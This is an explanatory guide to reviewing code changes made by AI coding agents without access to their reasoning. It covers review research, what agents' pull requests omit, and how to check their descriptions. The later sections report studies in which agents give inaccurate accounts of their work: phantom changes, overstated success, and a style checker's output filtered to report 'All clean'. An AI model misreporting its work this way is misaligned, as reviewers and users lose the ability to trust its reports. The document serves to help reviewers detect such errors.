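# Reviewing code written by AI models without access to the author's reasoning

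## What reviewers need from an author, and what a model cannot give them

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Reviewers look for mistakes and ask the author what the change is for, why it takes this form, and what else the author tried. Many of the changes they review now come from coding agents, language models that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and submit the result with little human direction. Reviewers have the same questions about an agent's changes, but often nobody can answer them.

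### How a change reaches the codebase

A team keeps its program in a repository, a shared store of files that also holds every earlier version. Suppose an online shop looks up exchange rates on a bank's server, and customers complain that the checkout sometimes fails. A developer finds that the shop gives up on the bank after two seconds, and edits one line:

```
- rates = fetch_rates(timeout=2)
+ rates = fetch_rates(timeout=10)
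```

This is a diff, which shows the lines a change removes and adds but not how they came about. The developer then opens a pull request, which shows the team the diff with a title and a short description. Automated checks immediately build the program, run the project's tests and report the result. A colleague reads the diff, perhaps asks why ten seconds and not five, and either requests changes or approves. Merging the pull request adds the new line to the shared codebase.

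The procedure is lighter than the earlier code inspection, which Fagan formalised in 1976. In an inspection, a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Researchers gathered evidence that inspections find defects, but the meetings were cumbersome, and Votta later found that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time an inspection took. Many organisations instead adopted informal review, done in a software tool as a regular part of the work, which Bacchelli and Bird call "modern code review" in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013).

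### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, sorting 570 review comments by topic, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main motive, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Improving code that already works, for instance by making it more readable, was close behind at 39%. Fewer programmers ranked finding a better solution (17%), keeping the team aware of changes (9%), spreading knowledge (8%) or sharing ownership of the code, so that more than one person can look after each part (6%), first. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have ranked several motives first.

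Only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Comments on improving the code made up 29%, and the second-largest group was questions and answers about what the change meant. Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers found few serious defects because they had trouble understanding the changes. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and in the interviews understanding was the difficulty that came up most clearly. One senior developer called "understanding the reason of the change" the hardest part of the job. Reviewers who lacked that understanding commented on formatting and obvious bugs instead.

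The reviewers read the description, ran the code and sent emails, and between 20% and 40% of the time they went to talk to the author in person. An earlier Microsoft study, by Sutherland and Venolia, found that the substance of review conversations is design rationale, the reasons for building something one way and not another. The evidence comes from one company in 2012, and in-person conversations leave no record to count. Still, it suggests that a good part of reviewing consisted of talking to the author.

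### Seven things reviewers ask about

In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) identified what reviewers want from these conversations. They took 900 discussion threads that began with a reviewer's question, from three large open-source projects (OpenStack, Android and Qt), and sorted the questions into seven information needs. The table applies these needs to the checkout example.

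| Information need | What a reviewer might ask | How a human author normally meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of an alternative solution | Would the project's existing retry function work better? | Weighs the proposal, or simply adopts it in the next version |
| Correct understanding | Does the limit apply to each attempt, or to the whole checkout? | Confirms or corrects the reading, sometimes adding a line of explanation to the files |
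| Rationale | Why ten seconds, and where exactly did it fail? | Recounts the failure or bug report behind the change |
| Code context | When would this call run with no network at all? | Points to the file and line that settle it |
| Necessity | Do we need this, if the bank is replacing its server? | Gives the reason, or concedes there is none |
| Specialised expertise | Who knows how the bank's server behaves under load? | Often cannot; another colleague joins the thread |
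| Splittable | Should the renamed log file go into a separate change? | Explains how the parts connect, or separates them |

Questions about alternatives were by far the most common, followed by questions checking the reviewer's own understanding and then questions about rationale. Questions about splitting a change were the least common. This ranking calls for some caution because Pascarella and colleagues found their threads by looking for question marks in written comments. Three quality consultants who saw the results said that questions about understanding were uncommon in their own reviews because they went to the colleague who wrote the code and asked in person when they did not understand something.

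The threads show that an author can settle a reviewer's question in a sentence. One reviewer asked of a piece of code, "Is this needed?" The author replied that it was probably required only in certain cases, adding "I generally add it regardless." The reviewer then knew that the author had added the code out of habit, not to meet a hidden requirement. Another reviewer suspected that part of a change was unrelated to the rest and belonged elsewhere. The author explained that the program needed the extra object to log the options for a deletion, and the reviewer accepted it.

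The developers Pascarella and colleagues interviewed start with the description and any linked bug report, and ask the author when these are not enough. One developer said, "you just ask him, and they are forced to answer you." Authors have to answer because the reviewer can withhold approval.

### When a model wrote the change

A coding agent could make the checkout change with an identical diff. It would receive an instruction, search the repository, run some commands, edit the line and submit a pull request with a fluent description. Its work session would then end.

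Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, list what an agent's pull request often omits: what the agent inspected, which alternatives failed, and what evidence supports its claim to have verified the result. People also leave out information that reviewers need. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, call code "a lossy record of intent", meaning that it doesn't fully preserve what the change was supposed to achieve. A developer working with an agent may reject its first attempt, add a constraint, drop a design and settle on something that works. The final diff usually records neither the reasons for these decisions nor the assumptions that were still uncertain at the end.

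Part of the missing material did exist as text. Most current coding agents run on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act or answer, but the large commercial providers withhold it. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states, as of late November 2026, that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they must request it because the field is empty by default. Anthropic says it withholds the raw chain of thought to prevent misuse. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and supplies summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted representation of each reasoning step and an optional summary that may be empty.

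Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full chain of thought from its open-weight models, and notes that its hosted models will not offer this for now. This difference also limited Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) to open-weight models when they studied the reasoning of coding agents in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*.

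If a reviewer pastes the diff into a new session and asks about the ten seconds, the model will produce a reason, and it may be a good one. But the model will have based that reason on the diff and whatever else the reviewer supplied, with nothing from the earlier session, so it is a guess of the same kind the reviewer could make.

Someone who kept the original conversation can do the nearest equivalent of asking the author. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a program send the encrypted reasoning back with a follow-up question, so that the model generates its answer with the earlier reasoning in its input. OpenAI discards the old reasoning if the conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation, or, on its newest models, if the earlier conversation is edited. On several recent Anthropic models, the encrypted reasoning works only in the account that produced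 it or a linked one. The option is therefore available mainly to the person who submitted the change, and a reviewer in another organisation normally cannot use it. The chain of thought also stays hidden, and Anthropic's newer models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning. Any answer is new text, so the reviewer would have to check whether it agrees with the original reasons.

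That leaves the reviewer to ask the submitter, who may not know. Edward Yang, a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch who blogs as ezyang, gives an example in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025). Models tend to write overly defensive code, with error handling for situations that cannot arise. When Yang reviews such code, the submitter may disagree that it is a fault, or may never have read it. Yang's remedy is to expect more of submitters. If a model proposes a fix that Yang does not understand, Yang has it try other approaches until the diff is obviously correct, and only then asks a colleague to review it. This is one experienced developer's practice, and it works only if the submitter makes the same effort.

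The loss affects some of the seven needs more than others. Code context is mostly recoverable, because a reviewer with enough time, or another program, can trace it in the repository. A reviewer can check their understanding of the code by running it. Specialised expertise usually came from colleagues other than the author. Rationale is hard to recover, as is the part of necessity that depends on it, because both concern what the author knew and wanted at the time. The choice of ten seconds might come from a measurement of the bank's server, a line in the instruction, or a number common in similar code. The diff would be the same in all three cases, but only the measurement would show that ten seconds is enough.

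Estes and colleagues approach the matter from published studies of AI-written changes and find that necessity and splitting have become harder to settle, since reviewers often reject agents' pull requests as unwanted or too large. They also add four needs to the original seven:

- evidence that someone or something verified the change;
- its impact on the rest of the program, and whether it is complete;
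- agreement between the description and the code;
- provenance, meaning which agent and model produced the change and from what instruction.

The first three needs appear in older research under other names, and only provenance is new. Estes and colleagues compiled the list from other people's findings and have not yet tested with reviewers whether meeting these needs leads to better decisions.

### Four levels of access

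How much a reviewer can find out depends on what comes with the change. This usually falls into one of four levels, each including everything in the one before.

1. Diff only. The reviewer has the changed lines and the repository around them, and can run the program. Any view about purpose is an inference from the code.

2. Diff and description. This is the ordinary pull request. The description may state the purpose and report that the tests passed, but when the agent wrote it, it is the agent's account of its own work.

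3. Session record without chain of thought. The reviewer also has the log of the session: the instruction, the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their output. For the checkout change, the log might show that the agent first tried five seconds and saw a test fail. It may contain brief notes that the agent wrote beside its actions. A provider's summary of the reasoning belongs at this level too, since a summary is not the reasoning itself.

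4. Session record with chain of thought. The reviewer has the model's full working text as well. In practice this means an open-weight model and a submitter who saved the output.

Most public pull requests provide the second level. The third is available only if the submitter is willing to share a log, which Zhang and Sun point out can contain passwords, private details and conclusions the agent later abandoned. Reviewers can find answers to only some of their questions in a log.

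The fourth level can expose a misunderstanding that the agent's actions would not. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that followed a sound procedure but still submitted an incorrect change. The agent asserted in its chain of thought that the existing code already handled every email field in a numbered series, when the code handled only the first two. A reviewer who read and checked that claim would have found the fault.

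The sentence can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues examined 400 sessions by four open-weight models and extracted an average of 191 checkable statements about the task from each. These made up only 18.5% of the chain of thought; the rest included planning edits, finding files and tracking progress. At least 9.6% of the statements were false. Of the sessions that solved their task, 96.7% contained false statements, often without harm because the agent later corrected itself or the final code did not depend on the mistake. A reviewer with full access would therefore find many errors, few of which matter. The chain of thought also may not accurately describe what the model computed.

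### Reviewers without authors before

One could object that the missing author may matter less than it seems, because projects have always had to manage with code whose authors had resigned, moved to another team or forgotten what they meant. Even authors who were present did not always help. In the threads that Pascarella and colleagues collected, about 18% of reviewers' questions received no reply, and for most kinds of question the median wait for a first reply was somewhat under seven hours. One interviewee had seen descriptions that had nothing in common with the code.

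Much of the objection is right. Reviewers have long read tests and documentation to work out what code is for, and they can do the same with a model's code. Human authors also act from habit and give reasons after the fact. A model answers questions in seconds, and an agent's session can leave a complete log of its actions, which human authors almost never supply. With the third level of access, a reviewer may know more about how a change was made than a human author would remember about their own change a month later.

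Authors who resign or forget are mostly a problem for whoever maintains the code years later. At the time of review, the author had normally just finished the work and could still explain what the bug report left out. The 18% figure also overstates how often reviewers got no response, because authors often made a suggested change without replying. With a model's change, however, there may be nobody who can explain it even before anyone decides whether to accept it. According to an old argument in computing, a program exists partly as a theory in its programmers' heads. If so, a model's change can enter the codebase without anyone ever having held that theory.

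Discussing a change with a human author also has effects beyond that change. Developers interviewed by Bacchelli and Bird said that authors picked up team conventions and reviewers learned about new parts of the system. An author who has explained the ten seconds once will probably justify the next such number without being asked. A model carries nothing over from the exchange by itself. ezyang writes that today's models have no memory and must rediscover the system every time they run. A commenter on the post objected that projects now keep instruction and memory files for agents to read at the start of a session. These files help, but a correction made in review reaches the next session only if someone, or some tool, records it there.

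## Finding out what the change was meant to do

A reviewer who starts with the diff tends to infer the change's purpose from the code, and the code will then seem to fulfil it. To notice that a change does the wrong thing, the reviewer needs a statement of its purpose from another source, and should look for one before reading the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about review, describes how often this statement is missing when a model wrote the code. Reviewers then have to reconstruct the intent instead of checking the code against it, which slows and tires them.

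### Restating a vague request

Most changes begin with a request, which may be an issue (an entry in the project's public list of bugs and suggested improvements), a prompt to an agent, or a longer specification. Suppose the online shop has an issue that reads, in full, "Checkout fails sometimes, worse at weekends. Can we make it more robust?" A developer hands it to an agent, which submits a pull request that passes all tests. According to its description, the change waits longer for the bank's exchange rates, retries when the bank does not respond, falls back on rates stored the day before, and renames a log file.

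Before opening the diff, the reviewer collects what people wrote: the issue and its comments, the customer complaints behind it, and the prompt if the developer will share it. The reviewer then rewrites the request so that someone could check a change against it:

- Expected behaviour: if the bank answers within ten seconds, the customer can pay. If it does not, the customer sees a message and can try again.
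- Must not change: the shop charges each order once, at the current exchange rate.
- Out of scope: log files, and other pages that show exchange rates.
- Unknown: whether the weekend failures have the same cause, and how long customers will wait.

Hardly any of this is in the issue. The ten seconds come from the agent's description, and the rule about rates comes from the reviewer's knowledge of the shop. It helps to note where each line came from and to ask the person who opened the issue to confirm the list. Anything that person doesn't know either should stay on the list as an unknown, because a plausible guess would hide the fact that nobody has decided.

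The list already shows that falling back to yesterday's rates would break the rule about charging the current rate. The tests pass only because nobody wrote one for that rule. A reviewer who started with the code might well have thought the fallback was a sensible precaution.

Next, the reviewer checks whether the project needs the change. The reviewer searches for other pull requests that fix the same failure and finds out about any plans that would make the change pointless, such as the bank replacing its server next week.

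The reviewer also considers splitting the pull request. Two parts belong in separate pull requests if the team might accept one without the other, or might later need to undo only one. The log file can go in its own pull request. The stored rates need a decision from whoever is responsible for prices. The longer wait and the retries should stay together because both determine how long a customer waits on the checkout page.

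Reviewers have reason to consider splitting agents' pull requests more often than people's. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted merged pull requests by purpose and found more than one purpose in 39.9% of those made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 12.2% of those that people wrote without it. The difference is less serious than it sounds, because the most common combinations paired a feature, a fix or a restructuring with tests, which a reviewer would normally want together.

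### The parts of a rationale and where people record them

Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022) divided the rationale for a code change into 15 components, drawing on earlier research and on surveys and interviews with developers. Some, such as who made the change and when, are in the version history. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 63 changes to five widely used Java projects for the nine components that need interpretation. Two annotators read the commit messages (the notes developers attach when they save a change), issues, pull requests, review comments and code comments, and labelled the sentences that expressed each component.

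| Component | What it would answer about the checkout | Changes with it on record, of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the change achieve? | 61 |
| Need | Why does the shop need it? | 34 |
| Alternatives | What else did people consider? | 9 |
| Selected alternative | Which option did they settle on? | 4 |
| Validation | What shows that it works with a slow bank server? | 2 |
| Side effects | What happens to other pages that use the rates? | 2 |
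| Maturity stage | Is this a lasting fix or a stopgap? | 1 |
| Constraints | How long may a customer wait? | 0 |
| Dependency | Does it rely on some other change? | 0 |

Developers almost always recorded the goal of a change, but they recorded why it was needed only about half the time. For 24 of the 34 changes with a recorded need, the need appeared only outside the commit message, mostly in issues and pull requests. For example, a developer removed a feature called ALPN from OkHttp, a networking library, with the message "Dropping ALPN support", which gives only the goal. Two linked issues contained the reason, an Android bug that could crash the program, and one of them also listed workarounds that developers had considered. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that when people adapt packaged instructions for agents,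 their commit messages typically describe the outcome of a change but not the need for it.

A reviewer who wants to know why a change was needed should open the linked issues early and expect to read a lot. Even in the issues that contained some rationale, only about a fifth of the sentences expressed it.

These are small numbers from open-source changes dating from 2021 or earlier, before coding agents. Sun and colleagues left out chats and mailing lists, where developers may have discussed more, but they also dropped very large and mixed changes to study cases where a rationale was likely to exist. The empty row for constraints is the biggest problem for a reviewer, because constraints are what must not change. The reviewer will usually have to get them from colleagues, existing tests or experience of the system.

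Sun and colleagues also built Argus, which uses a language model to find and summarise sentences about a change's goal, need and alternatives. On 50 changes that they had not used to develop it, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were relevant. Twelve Java programmers judged its summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, but nobody measured whether the summaries improved their review decisions. Such a tool can save a reviewer from searching for this information, but it can't find a need that nobody wrote down.

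### Why agents' pull requests fail

The reasons for rejection give some idea of how often purpose is the problem. In the early study by Watanabe and colleagues, which covers Claude Code's first two months in 2025, projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with the agent and 91.0% of an equal number that the same people made without it. Of the 92 agent pull requests that were rejected, 59 were rejected without explanation. Another 11 were rejected because the team had chosen a different solution, three because the change was too large, one for lack of value, and one because it conflicted with the community's interests. Short descriptions were hardly the problem, since the agent's had a median length of 355 words, against 56 for the human ones.

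*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five agents, taking 109 rejected pull requests from each and another 109 from people. Again most, 69.0% of the agents' and 62.4% of the people's, had no stated reason for the rejection. The missing reason is for closing the pull request, which the submitter sometimes did on the same day, so these figures do not show that the changes came without a rationale.

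These counts only weakly support what Estes and colleagues concluded about unwanted and oversized changes. Reviewers called eight of the agents' 545 pull requests too large, seven of them from Claude Code, and none of the 109 from people. But if people's pull requests were called too large at the same rate, a sample of 109 would contain none about one time in five. Projects turned down four of the agents' changes and three of the people's as outside their interests, a higher rate for people.

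Duplicated work is a much more common reason. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected agents' pull requests, of which 38 had since disappeared. No person had engaged with 228 of the others. That leaves 334 with an identifiable reason:

- 142 duplicated another pull request.
- 99 failed the project's automated checks.
- 34 were wrong or incomplete.
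- 24 added something the maintainers, the people who run the project, did not want.
- 7 had a description that showed a misunderstanding or gave almost no context. One maintainer replied that "it doesn't look like it belongs in our repo".
- 28 had other problems, such as the wrong branch, licensing, or an agent that ignored the reviewer's instructions.

Altogether, 56% of the identifiable reasons concerned the pull request's place in the project rather than the quality of its code. A reviewer can often find such a problem without reading the diff, and a search for duplicates takes a few minutes. That search would not prevent all 142 cases, since some maintainers had combined several pull requests into one.

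*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes somewhat more rejections to the agent. Of the 353 rejections sampled, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% came from workflow causes such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The unexplained share is lower partly because the study excluded pull requests without any human comment and counted failed tests as a reason. Technical failures are also fairly common among rejected bug fixes. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 18.1% of 326 rejected fixes failed tests and another 15.3% were wrong or incomplete.

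Most of this evidence comes from popular public projects in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A more capable agent will fail fewer tests, but it can still produce an unwanted change if someone asks for one.

### Attaching the prompt

Reviewers would have less to reconstruct if submitters explained the purpose of a change. The easiest way is to attach the prompt. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers could use the prompt to check the code against the intent. But a prompt can be as vague as the issue it came from. The first prompt also omits later corrections, so some tools store the whole session, which gives the reviewer far more to read.

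Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, proposes that outsiders send a prompt instead of code. In jPOS's *Prompt Requests* (2026), each request describes the problem, its context in the project, the expected risks and side effects, the prompt, and the intended outcome with tests. The maintainer can then argue about the plan before any code exists. The format explicitly includes several things that Sun and colleagues seldom found on record. But the maintainer has to generate the code and pay for it, and must still review it because the same prompt can produce different code each time.

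### Agreeing a specification first

In specification-driven development, a developer and an agent write a document describing the intended behaviour, and the agent works from it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 public repositories. Some practitioners said that reading the agent's draft showed them what it had misunderstood and what they had not yet decided. Any careful planning might have the same benefit.

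One team found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and took about twice as long. Practitioners mostly wrote specifications for new features and skipped them for bugs and small tasks, so the checkout issue probably would not have had one.

A specification can also become outdated. If it sets a session limit of 30 minutes but the code uses 60, the agent may have made a mistake, or the team may have later decided on 60 without updating the specification. An automatic comparison detects the mismatch in either case, but a person has to know which limit the team wanted in order to tell whether the code or the specification is wrong.

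Often nobody reads the specification closely. Most of the interviewees who had not released a specification tool of their own read only parts of it or passed it to another agent for review. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, although people may have discussed them elsewhere. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can appear in all three, leaving them consistent but wrong. The problem statement and the acceptance criteria (the conditions under which the change counts as correct) are most worth a reviewer's time. Most participants who set or checked those criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that these participants prevented defects.

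Tests of specifications have so far covered their effect on the code, not on its review. One team wrote on Reddit that after months of use "We couldn't prove it improved the code". *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) documents agents' work under enforced checks but has no control condition. Spec Kit Agents adds checks against the repository to a specification tool. Zhang and Sun cite a more favourable result for it, in which it improved the judged quality of the output on a controlled set of tasks.

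A statement of intent can be useful even if it is short. According to Zhang and Sun's summary of work by Sayagh, the issues that led to merged pull requests by GitHub's agent Copilot tended to be short, limited in scope and explicit about the relevant files. Issues that relied on a lot of outside context did worse. Easy tasks may be easier to describe briefly, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

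### Submitting the knowledge instead of the code

In Zhang and Sun's proposal, the Knowledge-Based Pull Request, an outside contributor's code serves as evidence of what they need. The contributor builds a working version with an agent. Other agents then extract the expected behaviour, constraints, things out of scope, rejected alternatives, evidence and open questions from the code, the tests and the session. The contributor corrects and confirms the result, since an agent may have invented a requirement. The project's reviewers decide whether they want the idea, and if they do, the project's own agent writes new code for ordinary review.

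This procedure separates the question of whether the project wants a change from the question of whether the code is good. It also adds several stages of work, and the contributor may no longer count as the author of the final code. The new code may lose something that worked in the original. Zhang and Sun consider the procedure too laborious for small fixes and recommend it for changes whose purpose is hard to reconstruct.

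They tried the package on seven small pull requests that projects had already merged, and scored the results themselves. Both the packages and ordinary summaries conveyed the intent in all seven cases, but only the packages connected claims to evidence, which they did every time. The packages captured only generic constraints, such as which files the change should touch, and missed the project's own rules about what to leave alone. No maintainers took part, so it is unknown whether the procedure saves them work.

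### Replacing or restricting the pull request

In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 documents by companies, maintainers and developers about how agents are changing these practices. Of the 44 that took a position, 20 favored keeping the pull request as the unit of work, sometimes with extra tools or records. Another 12 favored restricting who may submit one, 11 favored replacing it, and one favored abandoning both pull requests and human review. The proposed replacements included prompt requests like Revilla's, but Treude and Baltes found no report of a project using them for outside contributions.

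The only replacement reported to be in use was Delta, from the code-editor company Zed. A reviewer opens the conversation in which the agent made the change and asks it to explain or revise the code. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own repository this way. The reviewer can easily refer to the request and later corrections, but still needs to check the agent's explanations. Delta does not solve the problem of outside contributors, and Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor.

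Projects most often responded with restrictions. The Rust project accepts model-generated changes only under several conditions, one of which is that the contributor arranged the change beforehand, so the project can decide whether it wants the change before anyone spends time on the code. Other projects go further. Latent Space's *pr not welcome* reports that tldraw and Flue refuse outside pull requests and have their maintainers' own agents make the changes, so a reviewer can ask the colleague who instructed the agent. Outsiders can still show what they want. Saffron (2025), in *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome*, suggests posting a short video or a link to a prototype in an issue or forum. But newcomers lose a way to learn the project and earn its maintainers' trust. Refusing outside pull requests also doesn't help when a colleague submits code without understanding it.

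None of the 50 documents reports a test of whether any of these arrangements improves review. Treude and Baltes plan to test this by giving developers agents' changes in four forms: the diff alone, with the prompt, with a short summary of the rationale, and with the full session record. They will measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time spent.

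## Checking what the model says about its own code

With a statement of intent in hand, the reviewer can turn to what the agent wrote about its own change: the description on the pull request, the report at the end of the session, and its answers if anyone asks it questions. Suppose the developer has resubmitted the checkout change with only the longer wait and the retries, and the agent has written this description:

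> The shop now waits up to ten seconds for the bank's exchange rates and retries twice, so customers can pay even when the bank is slow. I chose ten seconds because the bank's server can take eight at busy times. I also added a test for a slow bank server.

These statements need different kinds of checking.

| Statement | What it concerns | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "This adds a test for a slow bank server" | What the change contains | Look for the test in the diff |
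| "Customers can pay even when the bank is slow" | What the code does | Run the checkout against a slow server |
| "I chose ten seconds because..." | Why the model wrote it that way | Usually cannot |

A reviewer can check a report that all tests passed by running the tests again. Suppose the model also writes that it set a timeout to ten seconds because the bank's server sometimes takes eight. Someone can measure the server's response times, but a reviewer has almost no way to find out whether they led the model to choose ten. Approval rarely depends on this, because the reviewer can judge whether ten seconds is long enough without knowing the model's reason.

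### Comparing the description with the diff

A description can mention work that the diff does not contain, or omit work that it does. To catch both, the reviewer compares them in both directions:

1. Split the description into single claims and find the lines that carry out each one. If a claim has no lines, the agent either did not do the work or did it somewhere the diff does not show, such as a server setting.
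2. Take each block of changed lines and find the claim it belongs to. If there is none, the description leaves something out.

The reviewer of the checkout change first looks in the diff for everything the description claims, and finds the ten seconds, the retries and a test with "slow server" in its name. But the simulated server in that test answers immediately, so the project still has no test of a slow server. The reviewer then looks for changes in the diff that the description doesn't mention, and finds a block in another file that changes how the shop rounds converted prices. The submitter should explain that block or remove it.

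In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) searched for such mismatches in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They scored each description on whether the agent had changed the types of file the description mentioned (40% of the score), whether its length suited the amount of changed code (30%), and whether its wording suited the kind of task (30%). They counted descriptions that scored below a threshold as clear mismatches and found 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Cognition's Devin to 8.7% for GitHub's Copilot.

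Two annotators then sorted 432 descriptions that partly or wholly disagreed with the code. In 45.4% of them, the main fault was that the description claimed work the diff did not contain, which Gong and colleagues call a phantom change. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. Five rarer types made up the rest. Phantom changes were most common in bug fixes and in pull requests that added tests, where they made up more than half of the mismatches. When the agent had restructured existing code, omissions were the main problem.

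Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. Merging took 55.8 hours on average for the mismatched ones, against 16.0 hours for the rest. Much of the gap in merge rates comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and markers such as "WIP" (work in progress), so many of Copilot's were probably pull requests that it opened with a plan and never finished. Excluding Copilot, the published figures imply that projects merged about 62% of the mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. A difference remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change. They could not determine whether the descriptions caused it, since careless code may come with careless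 descriptions.

The 1.7% is also a rough estimate. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of those it flagged were not clear mismatches. The score also doesn't account for what the code does. The checkout description would pass the file-type check because it mentions a test and the diff contains a test file. The researchers recommend three quick checks before any line-by-line comparison: whether the diff is empty, whether the description is too short for the amount of code, and whether it contains placeholder phrases.

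### Claims that the work succeeded

Checking individual claims reveals many more errors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports in which agents told users what they had done, and compared the claims with each session's earlier records. In 162 reports (37.2%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7%, because these were reports to a user during a session rather than pull request descriptions, and the check was much stricter.

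To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that the agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some claims had more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all results. The page still requested 100. | Which outcomes and conditions has anyone tried? |
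| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after filtering a style checker's output down to a line that showed only that the checker had run. | What does the full output contain? |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silence, although no test had isolated it. | What rules out the other causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed. | Which version does the evidence concern? |

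The agents had usually done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the pull request used a different branch. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. A passing test supports a claim only if it covers the outcome, conditions and version that the claim is about.

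These 339 claims include only errors that a user noticed, so the shares may differ among unnoticed errors. The claims come from public projects whose developers had agreed to log their sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they annotated from the same source, so the results may not apply to other models. In a larger set of sessions, they found inaccurate reports in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. Such episodes became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports.

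Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared final reports with the records in tasks where coding agents built or improved other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which asserted completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. The numbers are small, but reviewers should probably spend most of their checking time on claims of success and treat an admission as a good place to start looking for defects.

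The submitter can make claims of success easier to check by having the agent give the version, the test conditions and what it has not yet tried. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest a report that gives the result with the stand-in and adds that startup with the real service "remains to be checked". They have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. They also built a detector that compares a report with the session record. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 59.7% when they simply asked a model to look for them. A reviewer needs the session record to use the detector. Even with it, someone has to run the code to find out what it does, and to measure its speed if the model claims to have made it faster, since projects have merged performance fixes that brought no gain.

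### Asking for an explanation

The reviewer may still want to know why the agent chose ten seconds. They can ask a model in three ways, each of which gives it different material to work from.

| Where to ask | What the answer can draw on | What it cannot reliably supply |
|---|---|---|
| The old session, resumed | The instruction, the commands and their output, and the earlier reasoning if the provider accepts it back | An account of steps the model never wrote down |
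| A new session with the same model | The diff, the repository and anything else the reviewer supplies | Anything that happened in the old session |
| A different model | The same material as in a new session, with different tendencies | Anything that happened in the old session, or the first model's tendencies |

Resuming the session gives the model more material, but not a memory like a person's. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can add one word to the board. The words help them reach a solution, but they don't have to show every calculation, and an outsider may misunderstand them. A language model also writes one token at a time, and only the text so far carries over from one step to the next.

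If the agent tried five seconds and saw a test fail, the resumed session contains that event, so the model can point to it and the submitter can find it in the log. If the agent wrote ten seconds without comment, the model can only reread the same text and generate a reason that fits. The reviewer should therefore ask a resumed session about events, such as what the agent tried and what output it saw, and request the log entry each time. In a new session, questions about how the code works are more useful, because the model can answer them from the repository.

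### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it states what led to the output. A model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even though the answers were wrong.

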